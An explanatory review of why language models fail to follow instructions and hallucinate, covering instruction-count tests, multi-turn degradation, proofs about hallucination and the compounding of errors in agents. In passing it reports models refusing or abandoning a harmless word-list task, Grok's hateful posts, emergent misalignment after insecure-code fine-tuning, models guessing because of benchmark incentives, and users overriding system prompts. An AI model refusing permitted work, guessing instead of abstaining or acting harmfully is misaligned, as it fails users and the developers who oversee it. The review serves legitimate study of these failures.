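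Models fell short even on simpler tasks. When the researchers asked for an even or an odd number, with five examples, Qwen3-4B was perfect, but Gemma3-4B was not fully controllable. When they asked for a sentence with a given average word length, Gemma could reliably reach 61% of the range, SmolLM3 18% and Qwen only 7%. Qwen often produced stock sentences, such as the one about the quick brown fox. The best model on one task could be the worst on another, so a developer can't assume that a model that succeeds with tone will also handle length.

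Cheng and colleagues also tested image generators. For each of 80 kinds of object, they asked for between 0 and 20 objects on a white background and counted the results with a detection program. The best generator, FLUX-s, was off by 3.52 objects on average for a typical kind of object, though it drew more objects when asked for more. The detection program may have miscounted some crowded pictures. When asked to put an object in a corner, the generators tended to put it in the centre.

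Colour saturation shows most clearly that a model may be capable of an output but not reliably produce it when asked. Across all the requests, FLUX-s and an older generator, SDXL, produced pictures at every level of saturation, but the level requested had almost no effect on the level produced (the correlation was below 0.1).

Most of these tests used greedy decoding. When the language models sampled instead, the results varied more and followed the requests somewhat less closely, but the overall pattern stayed the same. Randomness was therefore not the main obstacle to control in these tasks.

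The language models were small (14 billion weights or fewer), and the tasks were narrow. The statistical guarantees apply only to the requests, openings and scoring programs the researchers chose. A finding that a model is not controllable means only that the chosen requests didn't work. A cleverer prompt of the kind Bhargava and colleagues searched for might succeed.

### Many instructions at once

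Commercial prompts often contain dozens or hundreds of instructions. *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) introduces IFScale, a test of how many a model can follow. The model is asked to write a business report that includes every word on a given list in its exact form, so "customers" doesn't count if the list has "customer". A program then counts how many of the words appear. The best of the 20 models tested included 68% of the words when the list had 500.

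That result is already out of date. Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* (2026) describes a May 2026 repeat of the test. Three of the original models performed much as before, but newer ones began to reach 100% at 500 words. Arize had to expand the vocabulary to 10,000 words to find their limits.

| Model | What happened with longer lists |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Began to drop words at about 750 and missed nearly half of 2,000 |
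| Claude Opus 4.7 | Included about half of 5,000, but sometimes refused to answer |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Did very well up to 5,000, then often used up its output allowance on reasoning and wrote little or no report |
| GPT-5.5 | Included 99% up to 5,000, apart from one dip at 4,000, then sometimes stopped and explained that the task was impractical |

Claude's refusals show how instructions can interact in ways their author didn't intend. Arize attributes them to a safety filter that reacted to combinations of words such as "anthrax" and "cyanide", which became more likely as the list grew. Removing suspicious words from the vocabulary reduced the refusals but did not stop them.

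Arize sells software for monitoring AI products, its results have not been peer reviewed, and it made fewer than a hundred calls to GPT-5.5. The company also points out that including words is only a stand-in for following instructions in general. It is an easy one, because each word can go in its own sentence without affecting the others. The score is also lenient, since a report that contains 99% of 5,000 words still lacks 50 of them, and a contract missing 50 required clauses would be a failure.

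Models follow some instructions less reliably than others, even one at a time. According to *When Instructions Multiply* (2025), GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, obeyed a ban on commas every time and included required keywords 98% of the time. It wrote the right number of bullet points 88% of the time, paragraphs 87% of the time, and sentences 73% of the time. If a prompt combined the last four instructions and failures were independent, the model would follow all four in 55% of its answers.

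Failures to follow different instructions seem to be nearly independent, at least in text. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, a paper for ICML 2026, Vasileva gave 14 models between 1 and 12 constraints on the same piece of text and checked each constraint with a fixed program. Across more than 82,000 answers, failing one constraint was almost unrelated to failing another (average correlation 0.017). Pairs of constraints hardly interfered with each other, so the main problem was that each constraint added its own chance of failure. Across all the models, compliance became unreliable beyond five or six constraints.

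Independent failures alone do not fully explain these results. They would keep pushing performance towards zero, but it stopped falling at about 16%, so some combinations may stay easy however many constraints there are. As the list grew, performance also deteriorated 2.4 times as fast on constraints about how parts of the text relate to each other as on constraints about individual words. The difficulty of these constraints when tested alone did not predict this difference, so a developer who tests each instruction separately will not learn where performance will fall most in the full prompt.

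In a second task, models had to choose objects in a picture that met several conditions. Their failures were strongly correlated (0.89). A model that misread the scene tended to fail many conditions together, but adding conditions barely reduced performance when a model interpreted the scene accurately.

The two limits, five or six constraints and several thousand words, are compatible because they apply to different kinds of instruction. Arize measured the share of instructions a model followed, and the model could meet them one after another. Vasileva asked for one text with several properties at once, including relations between its parts. Most real prompts contain both kinds of instruction, so neither number is a safe limit for a system prompt.

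### Instructions spread over a conversation

People often explain what they want a little at a time. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested whether this changes the result. They took fully described tasks, such as writing a function or a database query, and split each description across several messages. One task was a word problem about how long a boy needs to make 60 snowballs. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before the boy is ready, and then adds in later messages how many he makes in an hour, how many he needs and how fast they melt.

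A language model played the user and revealed at most one piece of the task description per turn. The researchers ran more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models on six kinds of task. Average performance was 90% when the models got the whole description at once and 65% when they got it in pieces. (The abstract gives the average drop as 39%, which must be averaged differently, since a fall from 90 to 65 is 28%.) Performance dropped even in two-turn conversations.

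The models did worse in conversations than with a single message, even though the single message allowed only one attempt. A conversation ended as soon as any attempt was correct, so a model could answer wrongly several times and still succeed.

The researchers compared the best and worst runs of the same task. The best runs were only slightly worse than with a single message, while the gap between the best and worst runs, which they call unreliability, grew a great deal. The models could still solve most of the problems, but whether they did depended much more on how the conversation went.

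When the model failed, it had usually answered too early. It filled the gaps in the description with assumptions, wrote a long, complete solution, and kept building on that solution even when later messages contradicted it. The early answer stayed in the conversation and made later text more likely to repeat the same mistake.

The Decoder's *AI chatbots become dramatically less reliable in longer conversations* reports that neither lowering the temperature nor having a program repeat the user's instructions made a meaningful difference. Greedy decoding would make a bad conversation repeatable without making it better. The models did well when they had the full description from the start, so a user who notices that a conversation has gone wrong may do better to start a new chat with all the requirements in one message.

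The simulated users always provided all the necessary information in the end and stayed on the subject, so Laban and Hayashi think that models do worse in real conversations. But real users might notice an early mistake and correct it, which the simulation did not model. The strongest models in the test, such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, date from 2025. The gains on IFScale since then suggest that newer models might lose less performance in long conversations, but IFScale tests a long list given in one message rather than a description that arrives in pieces.

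### Asking for a particular amount of chance

A game designer might want a character to attack on 70% of turns and retreat on the others. As a prompt instruction, this is unusual because it specifies how often each answer should appear over many runs, so no single answer can be right or wrong.

To comply, the model would have to give "attack" a probability of exactly 0.7, and the decoding would have to leave that probability unchanged. Even a model that assigned the correct probabilities would fail at most temperature settings. The table shows how often such a model's character would attack at different temperatures.

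| Decoding | Share of attacks |
|---|---|
| Greedy | 100% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 84% |
| Temperature 1 | 70% |
| Temperature 2 | 60% |

The model has no direct access to these settings. It also learned its probabilities from text, in which people who claim to choose at random favour certain numbers, so a request for a random number between 1 and 100 may well produce a few numbers far too often. When a prompt asks for twenty random choices in one answer, the earlier choices also influence the later ones.

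Bhargava and colleagues list control over a whole output distribution among the open problems of their field. The designer can easily avoid this problem by having ordinary software draw a random number and tell the model which action to describe.

### When instructions conflict

A hosted model usually receives instructions from several sources. The provider or developer writes the system prompt, the user writes a message, and a web page or document that the model reads may also contain instructions. Special tokens mark where each part begins and ends, and developers train their models to give the system prompt priority. But these markers are also part of the input, and they influence the probabilities of the next token as the rest of the text does. No separate mechanism inside the model blocks a user's message that contradicts the system prompt.

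The theory of Wolf and colleagues also covers system prompts that encourage good behaviour. Under somewhat stronger assumptions, a user can still write a prompt that overcomes such a system prompt, but it has to be longer, roughly in proportion to the system prompt's length. In their experiment with Llama 2, the default system prompt delayed the change in behaviour by about one sentence. The model's own replies also offer some protection. If it refuses an improper request early in a conversation, the refusal stays in the text and makes further refusals more likely, so the user has to write more to overcome it. The same mechanism made early mistakes persist in the conversations that Laban and Hayashi studied, but here it helps the developer.

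Llama 2 is an old model, and developers have since trained newer ones specifically to resist such attempts, so the size of the effect has surely changed. A system prompt still strongly influences the output but doesn't guarantee it, so developers who need a strict guarantee put the check in ordinary code.

Instructions can also cause harm when nobody is trying to defeat them. In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, published antisemitic posts and praise for Hitler on the social network X. xAI apologised a few days later and said it thought an update to the software around the model had mistakenly restored some old instructions, which were active for about 16 hours. The company said the underlying language model had not changed.

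According to xAI, three instructions were mainly responsible. They told Grok to be blunt and not worry about offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. None of them mentioned Jews or Hitler, and in a friendly discussion they might have produced nothing worse than a few rude jokes. In threads that already contained hateful posts, xAI said, they led Grok to match those posts when it should have refused or answered responsibly.

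This account comes from xAI, and outsiders can't check most of it. The company also had a reason to blame a few lines of text rather than the model, because deleting text is quicker and cheaper than retraining a model. A better-trained model might not have praised Hitler when given the same instructions and threads, so the prompt can't be the whole explanation.

xAI's engineers had the full text of the instructions in plain English, but they couldn't tell from reading it which lines had caused the problem. They had to remove lines, run the model again and compare the results.

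## Can training bring the error rate to zero?

Developers can also change the model itself. They first pretrain it to predict text from a very large collection, which produces a base model. In post-training, they adjust the weights further, for example by rewarding good answers. This makes many errors rarer, but there is a simple argument that no amount of training can remove them all.

Softmax gives every token a probability above zero, because an exponential is never zero. Every possible text, including every false one, therefore has a probability above zero. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, accept this argument but point out that it doesn't establish how often a model hallucinates, or produces a plausible falsehood. If a wrong token's score is 30 below the right one's, the right token is about ten trillion times as probable at temperature 1. At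 a million draws a day, the wrong token would appear about once in 29,000 years.

Many products don't meet the argument's condition anyway, because top-k and top-p sampling set the probability of most tokens to zero, and greedy decoding leaves only one possible text per prompt. But these methods remove improbable tokens, which aren't necessarily the false ones. If a model gives a wrong birthday a probability of 40%, top-k and top-p sampling will usually keep it. The error rate therefore still depends on how much probability training leaves on false statements.

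### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala show that pretraining can lead a model to hallucinate at a substantial rate even if the training text contains no errors. Their result concerns arbitrary facts, such as what a particular person ate for lunch last Tuesday, which nobody can work out from other facts. It does not apply to arithmetic, where a model can learn the rules.

The result depends on calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days for which she forecasts a 30% chance of rain. Kalai and Vempala call a language model calibrated if the statements it generates with a given probability appear, on average, with the same probability in natural text. Pretraining encourages calibration because it rewards accurate prediction.

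Suppose the training text contains ten statements about birthdays. Four give Einstein's, three give Marie Curie's, and the other three each concern a different person who appears nowhere else. The share of statements that appear exactly once, here 30%, is a standard estimate of how many future statements will be new. A calibrated model therefore gives at least about 30% of its probability to birthdays it hasn't seen. It can't tell which dates are right, and only one date in 365 is right for each person, so nearly all of that 30% goes to false statements. (Ten statements are too few for a reliable estimate, but the reasoning is the same for a billion.)

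In its simplest form, the bound holds with a probability of at least 99%:

$$\text{hallucination rate} \ge \text{MF} - \text{Mis} - 300\,\frac{|F|}{|H|} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

MF is the share of training statements whose fact appears only once, Mis measures how far the model is from calibration, and n is the number of training statements. |F| and |H| are the numbers of possible true and false statements. The bound also assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. For lunches, |H| is vastly larger than |F|, so the third term is tiny. If half of all lunch reports appear only once, a calibrated model will invent about half of the lunches it reports. But for birthdays, the third term is 300/364, or 0.82, which makes this version of the bound almost useless.

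Titles of books and articles usually appear many times in the training text, so the lower bound on their hallucination rate is close to zero. Invented references must therefore have another cause, perhaps the model's limited capacity. Despite the title of their paper, "Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate", Kalai and Vempala warn against concluding that hallucination is inevitable, because post-training can reduce it, though this makes the model less calibrated.

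In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested how the hallucination rate changes with the share of facts that appear only once in the training text. They used n-gram models, which predict each word from only the few words before it. As that share rose from 0 to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0 to about 50%. The rate may have stayed well below the share because the models also became less calibrated. Giving extra weight to 312 examples, about 6% of the training text, made calibration worse but halved hallucination in some cases. Results from such simple models may not apply to modern ones.

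Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, argue that giving up calibration isn't enough by itself. They work in the same framework and measure how much probability a model gives to statements absent from its training data. If the training data are all true, a model that only repeats them never hallucinates, but one that goes beyond them will hallucinate with high probability, and more data alone doesn't prevent this. The proof assumes, however, that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. A model that has learned to add can correctly write a sum it has never seen, so the result doesn't cover everything new that a model produces.

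### Generating compared with judging

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, derive a bound for errors of any kind by comparing generation with a yes-or-no task. The task is to judge whether a statement is valid. Half of the test statements are valid ones drawn from the training distribution, and half are errors drawn at random. Any base model can act as the judge if a statement counts as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The model's error rate when generating text is then at least

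$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here err_iiv is the share of test statements it misjudges ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), and |V| is the number of valid statements. The number δ measures miscalibration by comparing the share of the model's output that consists of statements above the threshold with the share of the training distribution that does.

The factor of 2 comes from how the test is built. Each error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test. If the model wrongly accepts an error, it must generate that error with a probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice the error's share of the test. Wrongly rejected statements also count double. The model gives them too little probability, and the missing probability goes to errors, apart from the amounts that the last two terms subtract.

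Suppose a model misjudges 10% of statements about birthdays and δ is 0.01. For each person there are 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know". The model will then err in at least 0.20 − 2/364 − 0.01, or about 18%, of its statements.

The proof assumes error-free training data and a finite set of plausible statements. The bound is informative only if errors far outnumber valid statements and δ is small. Pretraining tends to keep δ small because a model with a large δ could improve its predictions just by rescaling its probabilities.

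The same approach gives a minimum error rate for birthdays. In Kalai and colleagues' summary, if 20% of birthday facts appear once in the training data, base models should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. The full formula subtracts corrections that depend on the amount of data. For a calibrated model in this example, the guaranteed minimum is about 19% with a billion training examples, but only about 8% with a million.

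A better model can eliminate some of the errors that the formula covers. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered "2" or "3". DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled out the word and correctly counted one. Such an improvement doesn't help with a birthday missing from the training data, unless the model can look it up or decline to answer.

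### Tests that reward guessing

Post-training can teach a model to answer "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues argue that popular benchmarks discourage this. Most give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention, so a random guess at a birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average, which is more than abstaining earns. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining, and one gave partial credit.

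They propose telling the model a confidence threshold t and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, with no points for abstaining. A model that has a probability p of being right can then expect to score

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

This is above zero only when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 90%, the penalty for a wrong answer is nine points, so a model that is 80% sure would lose one point on average by answering.

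The argument explains why developers who want high scores might end up with models that guess. It doesn't show how much of today's hallucination comes from this incentive. Changing the scoring would help only if developers trained their models to do well under the new rules.

### The dispute over inevitability

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) give a different kind of proof in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, using computability theory, which studies what any computer program can do. They take a numbered list of models and a numbered list of questions, and define the correct answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 as something other than model 2's, and so on. Every model on the list therefore gets at least one question wrong. A variation makes every model on the list wrong on infinitely many questions.

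The proof covers any architecture and any amount of training, but its "correct answers" are defined only to contradict the models' answers. It shows that no model can be right in every conceivable world, but not that models must be wrong about the capitals of Europe, or how often they must be wrong about anything. Xu and colleagues also give less contrived examples, such as listing every string of n characters made from two letters. The number of strings doubles with each added character and passes a billion at n = 30, so a model whose computing time grows only moderately with the length of the question can't list them all once n is large enough.

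Xu and colleagues recognise two ways around their theorem. It doesn't apply to a model that gets information about the correct answers from an outside source such as a database, and a model that never answers never hallucinates. Kalai and colleagues combine these ideas, pointing out that a program with a fixed list of questions and answers, a calculator and the reply "I don't know" for everything else would never hallucinate. They conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, though such a program would be a very limited chatbot.

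A program that never gives a wrong answer may also have to abstain on some questions that have a right one. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (Imamura, 2026) considers formal theories strong enough to express ordinary arithmetic, in which some statements can be proved and others can be disproved. Any program that always responds with "yes", "no" or an abstention must answer some of these statements wrongly or abstain on some of them. A program that instead searched for a proof or disproof would search forever on some statements. This is a worst-case result about mathematics, and Imamura does not estimate how often a real model errs or should abstain.

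Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, reply to Xu and colleagues that a model can fail on infinitely many questions and still make errors very rarely. Suppose users ask question 0 half of the time, question 1 a quarter of the time, question 2 an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that answers every question from 20 onwards wrongly fails on infinitely many questions, but in only about one use in a million.

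They prove that with enough correct training data, the probability of error can come as close to zero as anyone wants. However, the program in their proof memorises the training data and returns an empty text for any question it hasn't seen. The data it needs grow exponentially with the length of the questions. With 26 letters and a space, there are more than 10²⁸ possible strings of 20 characters. The theorem rules out one argument for a minimum error rate, but it doesn't offer a practical way to reach a low one. It is also compatible with Das and Srivastava's result, because a program that only memorises never makes a new statement.

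### Fewer errors or more answers

None of these proofs predicts a chatbot's error rate after post-training, so developers have to measure it. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post announcing the paper by Kalai and colleagues, says that GPT-5 hallucinates significantly less than earlier models but that the problem is hard to solve fully. The post compares two small models on SimpleQA, a set of short, difficult factual questions.

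| | o4-mini | GPT-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| No answer | 1% | 52% |

The newer model gave 49 fewer wrong answers per hundred questions and only two fewer correct ones. A leaderboard that counted only correct answers would rank it lower. The newer model still abstained too rarely to be trusted on these questions, since more than half of the answers it gave were wrong. Both models date from 2025, and people rarely ask questions this hard in ordinary use, so the figures illustrate the trade-off better than they describe current products.

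Whether it is better for a model to abstain more often depends on the use. A doctor checking a dose would probably prefer no answer to a wrong one, while someone looking for ideas may not mind a few mistakes. Imamura cites experiments by Nirman and colleagues in which many people preferred confident falsehoods to an admission of ignorance. Training models on such preferences may push them back towards guessing.

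### Changing one behaviour without moving others

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples, often to change one behaviour. Like any update to a model's weights, it can change other behaviours too. Kalai and colleagues cite work by Gekhman and colleagues in which fine-tuning a model on new facts at first reduced hallucination and later increased it. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The model then also gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to code, about 20% of the time on a set the researchers had selected.

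Activation steering leaves the weights alone and adjusts the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while it processes a text. Researchers record the activations for examples that show a behaviour, such as flattery, and for examples that don't. The difference between the two averages is the steering vector v. While the model generates text, they add a multiple of it to the activations h at some point in the network:

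$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

A positive α should strengthen the behaviour, and a negative α should weaken it. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can do this, but customers of a hosted model usually can't access its activations.

It is hard to tell in advance how well a steering vector will work. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) tested 50 behaviours and found no meaningful relationship between the success of steering and how much the activations differed between the two sets of examples.

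Side effects are also hard to predict. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) cites work by Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim in which behaviours still interfered with each other after the researchers had made their steering vectors orthogonal, meaning that no vector had any component in the direction of another. The paper also cites evidence that a vector that works on some prompts may fail on others. Researchers disagree about whether a vector's overlap with the directions linked to safety reveals its side effects, and most studies have measured those effects only after steering. Until forecasts improve, a developer who steers a model to reduce flattery also has to test whether it still refuses dangerous requests.

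## How do small error rates add up over many uses and long tasks?

Training can make a wrong answer rare, but a popular service gives rare events many chances to happen. If each use fails with probability p, the expected number of failures in N uses is Np. If failures are independent, the chance of at least one is

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

The table shows both numbers for a model that fails once in 100,000 uses.

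| Uses | Expected failures | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | over 99.99% |

The chance of at least one failure in 100,000 uses is only 63% because some sets of 100,000 uses contain two or three failures and others contain none. Someone who uses the model ten times a day would need 27 years to reach 100,000 uses and may never see the failure. A provider that handles a million requests a day would have about ten failures a day.

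OpenAI says it had 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. If each user made one request a week and one request in a million failed, there would be 1,200 failures a week. Many people make far more than one request a week, so the number of failures at that rate would be higher.

### Google's AI Overviews

Few services have both a measured error rate and a known volume, but Google's AI Overviews come close. The start-up Oumi tested them for the New York Times with 4,326 searches based on SimpleQA, a set of short, difficult questions. According to The Indian Express' *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, 85% of the answers were correct in October and 91% in February, after Google switched to a newer model. Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year.

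Sims, in *Google's AI search is producing millions of wrong answers every day*, puts the number of wrong answers at more than 57 million an hour. Five trillion searches a year is about 571 million an hour, and a tenth of that is 57 million. But this assumes that every search produces an AI Overview. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) found Overviews for only 13.7% of 55,393 trending queries in March and April. If that share held for all searches, and 9% of Overviews were wrong, there would be about 7 million wrong answers an hour. This estimate is also rough, because trending queries aren't typical of all searches, and the share was 64.7% among those phrased as questions.

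Google replied that the study had "serious holes". It objected that SimpleQA contains errors. *Analysis Finds That Google's AI Overviews Are Providing Misinformation* (Landymore) reports that Google also objected that the questions don't reflect what people actually search for. This second objection is strong, because a test made of hard questions will probably overstate the error rate on easy ones. Oumi also used AI to check the answers, and the checker can make mistakes. But even if only 1% of Overviews were wrong in ordinary use, the calculation above would give almost 800,000 wrong answers an hour.

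The number of wrong answers doesn't show whether people are worse off. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* points out that Oumi did not test whether users would have found better answers in the ordinary search results, which also contain errors.

Errors also add up within a single answer. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* found that 11.0% of claims lacked support. If an answer makes seven claims and each independently has an 11% chance of lacking support, the answer has a 56% chance of containing at least one unsupported claim. Readers can't confirm an unsupported claim from the links provided, though it may still be true.

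### When failures come together

The expected number of failures is Np whether or not the failures are independent. Correlation changes how they are spread over time. If every pair of uses has the same correlation ρ, the variance of the number of failures is

$$Np(1-p)\,[1+(N-1)\rho]$$

A model that is used a million times a day and fails once in 100,000 uses averages ten failures a day. If the failures are independent, the standard deviation is 3.2, and a day with more than 20 failures occurs about once in two years. A correlation of only 0.001 between failures raises the standard deviation to 100.

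In an extreme case, a service could run without failure for 364 days and then have 3,650 failures on one day. That is the same yearly total as ten failures a day, and a randomly chosen day is much less likely to include a failure. But a support team that can easily handle ten complaints a day would be overwhelmed on that one day.

Language models are prone to correlated failures because millions of users share the same weights and often the same system prompt. The restored instructions that xAI blamed for Grok's antisemitic posts were active for about 16 hours and affected many conversations. A systematic failure can also reach a large audience within hours when many people ask the same question, as they do after a disaster. NDTV's *Google's AI Overviews Provide Millions Of Incorrect Results Every Hour* reports that after the Air India crash in Ahmedabad, an Overview said the plane was an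 Airbus when it was a Boeing 787. Google removed the answer by hand.

### Harm per failure

A count of failures gives a clumsy sentence the same weight as a deleted database. Multiplying the failure rate by the average harm per failure helps when comparing services. Suppose a writing assistant fails once in 100 uses, and each failure costs the user ten cents' worth of time, while a payment agent fails once in a million uses, and each failure costs $1 million. The writing assistant fails 10,000 times as often, but its failures cost an average of a tenth of a cent per use, compared with one dollar for the payment agent.

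The average isn't enough if a single failure could ruin a company or injure someone, because no number of successful uses makes up for that. It also matters whether anyone notices the failure in time to undo it. A programmer knows at once when a program won't run, but a wrong dose that looks plausible may go unnoticed until it has done harm.

Providers may be liable for some of these errors. *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers* (Bonk, 2026) reports a June ruling that held Google responsible for false claims in its AI Overviews.

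### Does every step multiply the risk?

A long task can accumulate errors within a single use. Yann LeCun, a prominent critic of language models, has argued that this is a basic flaw in how they produce text. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course, and the model can't get back, the chance that an answer of n tokens is still correct is

$$(1-e)^n$$

The same formula applies to the steps an agent takes. With 99% success per step, the chance of completing 100 steps is only 37%, and for 1,000 steps it is about 0.004%. But modest improvements per step also have large effects. Raising the success rate from 99% to 99.9% increases the number of steps an agent has an even chance of completing from about 69 to about 693.

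The formula assumes that any error makes the whole task fail, that errors are independent, and that all steps are equally risky. If any wrong token made the task fail, a model that wrote 10,000 tokens of reasoning and was right half of the time could get only about 0.007% of tokens wrong. It seems more likely that many errors do no harm or that the model corrects them.

Suppose an agent makes an error on 1% of its steps but notices and repairs nine out of ten. Its rate of lasting errors is then 0.1% per step. This raises its chance of completing 100 steps without a lasting error from 37% to 90%, but over 1,000 steps the chance is again 37%. Self-correction at this fixed rate lets the agent take ten times as many steps with the same chance of success, but that chance still declines exponentially as the task gets longer.

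Some steps also matter more than others. Arbuzov and colleagues argue in *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) that errors concentrate at a small share of tokens, where the model makes a decision that affects what follows. This fits Wang and colleagues' finding that most tokens in a model's reasoning are nearly certain, though an uncertain token isn't necessarily an error.

Concentrating the same total risk in fewer steps doesn't improve the odds of success. If 100 steps have an average error rate of 1%, and all the risk falls on five of them, each of the five fails 20% of the time. The chance that all five succeed is 33%, slightly worse than the 37% for evenly spread risk. The odds improve when there are few decisive steps and the error rate on each doesn't rise in proportion. If those five steps failed only 1% of the time and the rest were safe, the agent would succeed 95% of the time. Knowing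 which steps are decisive would also let a developer check them more carefully.

### Errors that cause more errors

Assuming that errors are independent can also be too optimistic. A model learns from text written by people, but when it generates text, it builds on its own earlier output, including any mistakes. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) found that this mismatch made errors accumulate as the generated text grew longer, though its evidence comes from older models such as GPT-2.

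In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Sinha and colleagues tested whether models can carry out a long task that they don't need to plan. They gave each model a list of words paired with numbers, then asked it turn by turn to look up certain words and add their numbers to a running total. Each turn was easy, but accuracy fell as the task went on. When the researchers put wrong answers into earlier turns, the model made more mistakes in later ones. Larger models could keep going for longer, but size alone did not remove this effect. Models that reasoned before answering were much less affected by their earlier mistakes.

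*A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) found an even sharper decline on repetitive tasks with a fixed correct answer. Typically after 10 to 300 items, the chance of a fully correct result fell faster than it would if errors were independent. The models could process far longer texts, so their input length limit wasn't the main cause. The researchers suggest that errors at different positions influence each other, but they present this as a descriptive model and don't derive it from how language models work.

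These experiments show that a model can fail at a long task even if it makes few errors when tested on the individual steps. The tasks were artificial and gave little opportunity to check the result. A coding agent can run its program, read the error message and try again, so its errors may accumulate differently.

### A million steps without an error

MAKER, a system described in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), avoids much of this problem by dividing the task into very small pieces. Meyerson and colleagues used it to solve the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of discs between three pegs. Their version had 20 discs, which takes at least 1,048,575 (2²⁰ − 1) moves to solve.

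MAKER prompts a language model for one move at a time, giving it only the information it needs for that move instead of a long history of its own work. It repeats each prompt until one answer leads every other by k votes. It discards replies that are too long or have the wrong format, because these often contain other mistakes.

If each reply is right with probability p, and all the wrong replies agree with each other, the chance that the vote picks the right move is

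$$\frac{p^k}{p^k+(1-p)^k}$$

Suppose 99% of replies are right. One reply per move would give practically no chance of a perfect solution. Requiring a lead of three votes reduces wrong moves to about one in a million, which gives about a 34% chance of completing the whole puzzle. Requiring a lead of four raises that chance to 99% and takes about four replies per move. The required lead grows only slowly with the length of the task, so voting can overcome the exponential decay in the chance of success with a moderate number of extra replies.

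The Tower of Hanoi suits this method unusually well because the researchers supplied the strategy, every position has one correct next move, and a short description of the position contains all the information the model needs. Writing a legal brief is harder to divide into separate steps, because a decision on the first page may affect the last. As with any vote over samples, more votes don't help on a step that the model usually gets wrong.

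### Task length and the half-life of an agent

METR, a non-profit research organisation in California, measures how AI agents' success rates fall as tasks get longer. The tasks mostly involve software, and their length is the time a human expert would need, not the time the agent takes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the task length at which it is predicted to succeed half the time. The 80% horizon is the length at which its predicted success rate is 80%.

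In 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation for METR's results. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time, provided it hasn't failed already. This chance is called the hazard. If it is constant, success declines like a radioactive substance:

$$S(t) = 2^{-t/T_{50}}$$

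Here S(t) is the chance of completing a task of length t, and T₅₀ is the 50% horizon, the task length at which that chance is 50%. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. The 80% horizon should be about 0.32 times the 50% horizon (ln(0.8)/ln(0.5)), and the 99% horizon should be about 1/70 of the 50% horizon.

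For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, the measured 50% and 80% horizons were 59 minutes and 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough to the constant-hazard prediction, given the noise in the data. Another simple idea also fits. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* proposes treating task length as a difficulty rating, like the rating of a chess opponent. The simplest version of this idea makes the 80% horizon exactly a quarter of the 50% horizon, without assuming that errors accumulate over steps.

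Neither constant hazard nor the difficulty rating predicts Claude Opus 4.5's results well. On METR's original set of tasks, its 50% horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, according to the announcement reposted in *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*. From that figure, constant hazard predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes and the difficulty rating predicts 72 minutes, but METR's estimate was 27 minutes. At constant hazard, the model would fail about 6% of 27-minute tasks, whereas METR's estimate implies that it fails 20%, more than three times as many.

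### Why the 80% horizon was so short

Part of the gap may come from uncertainty about the longer horizon. METR's 95% confidence interval for it ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. At the lower end, a constant hazard rate would give an 80% horizon of 35 minutes, close to the 27 minutes measured.

Success rates also depend on the mix of tasks. METR attributed the gap to a flatter success curve, meaning that Opus 4.5 did comparatively well on longer tasks. According to a comment on the repost, the model completed about a quarter of the tasks lasting two to four hours but half of those lasting four to 16 hours. According to another comment, the two-to-four-hour tasks were mostly cybersecurity tasks, and only 14 tasks lasted between one and four hours. Extra length alone can't make a task easier to complete, so the groups must differ in other ways.

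Failures on very easy tasks can also distort both horizons. METR fits the curve

$$S(t) = \frac{1}{1+(t/T_{50})^{\beta}}$$

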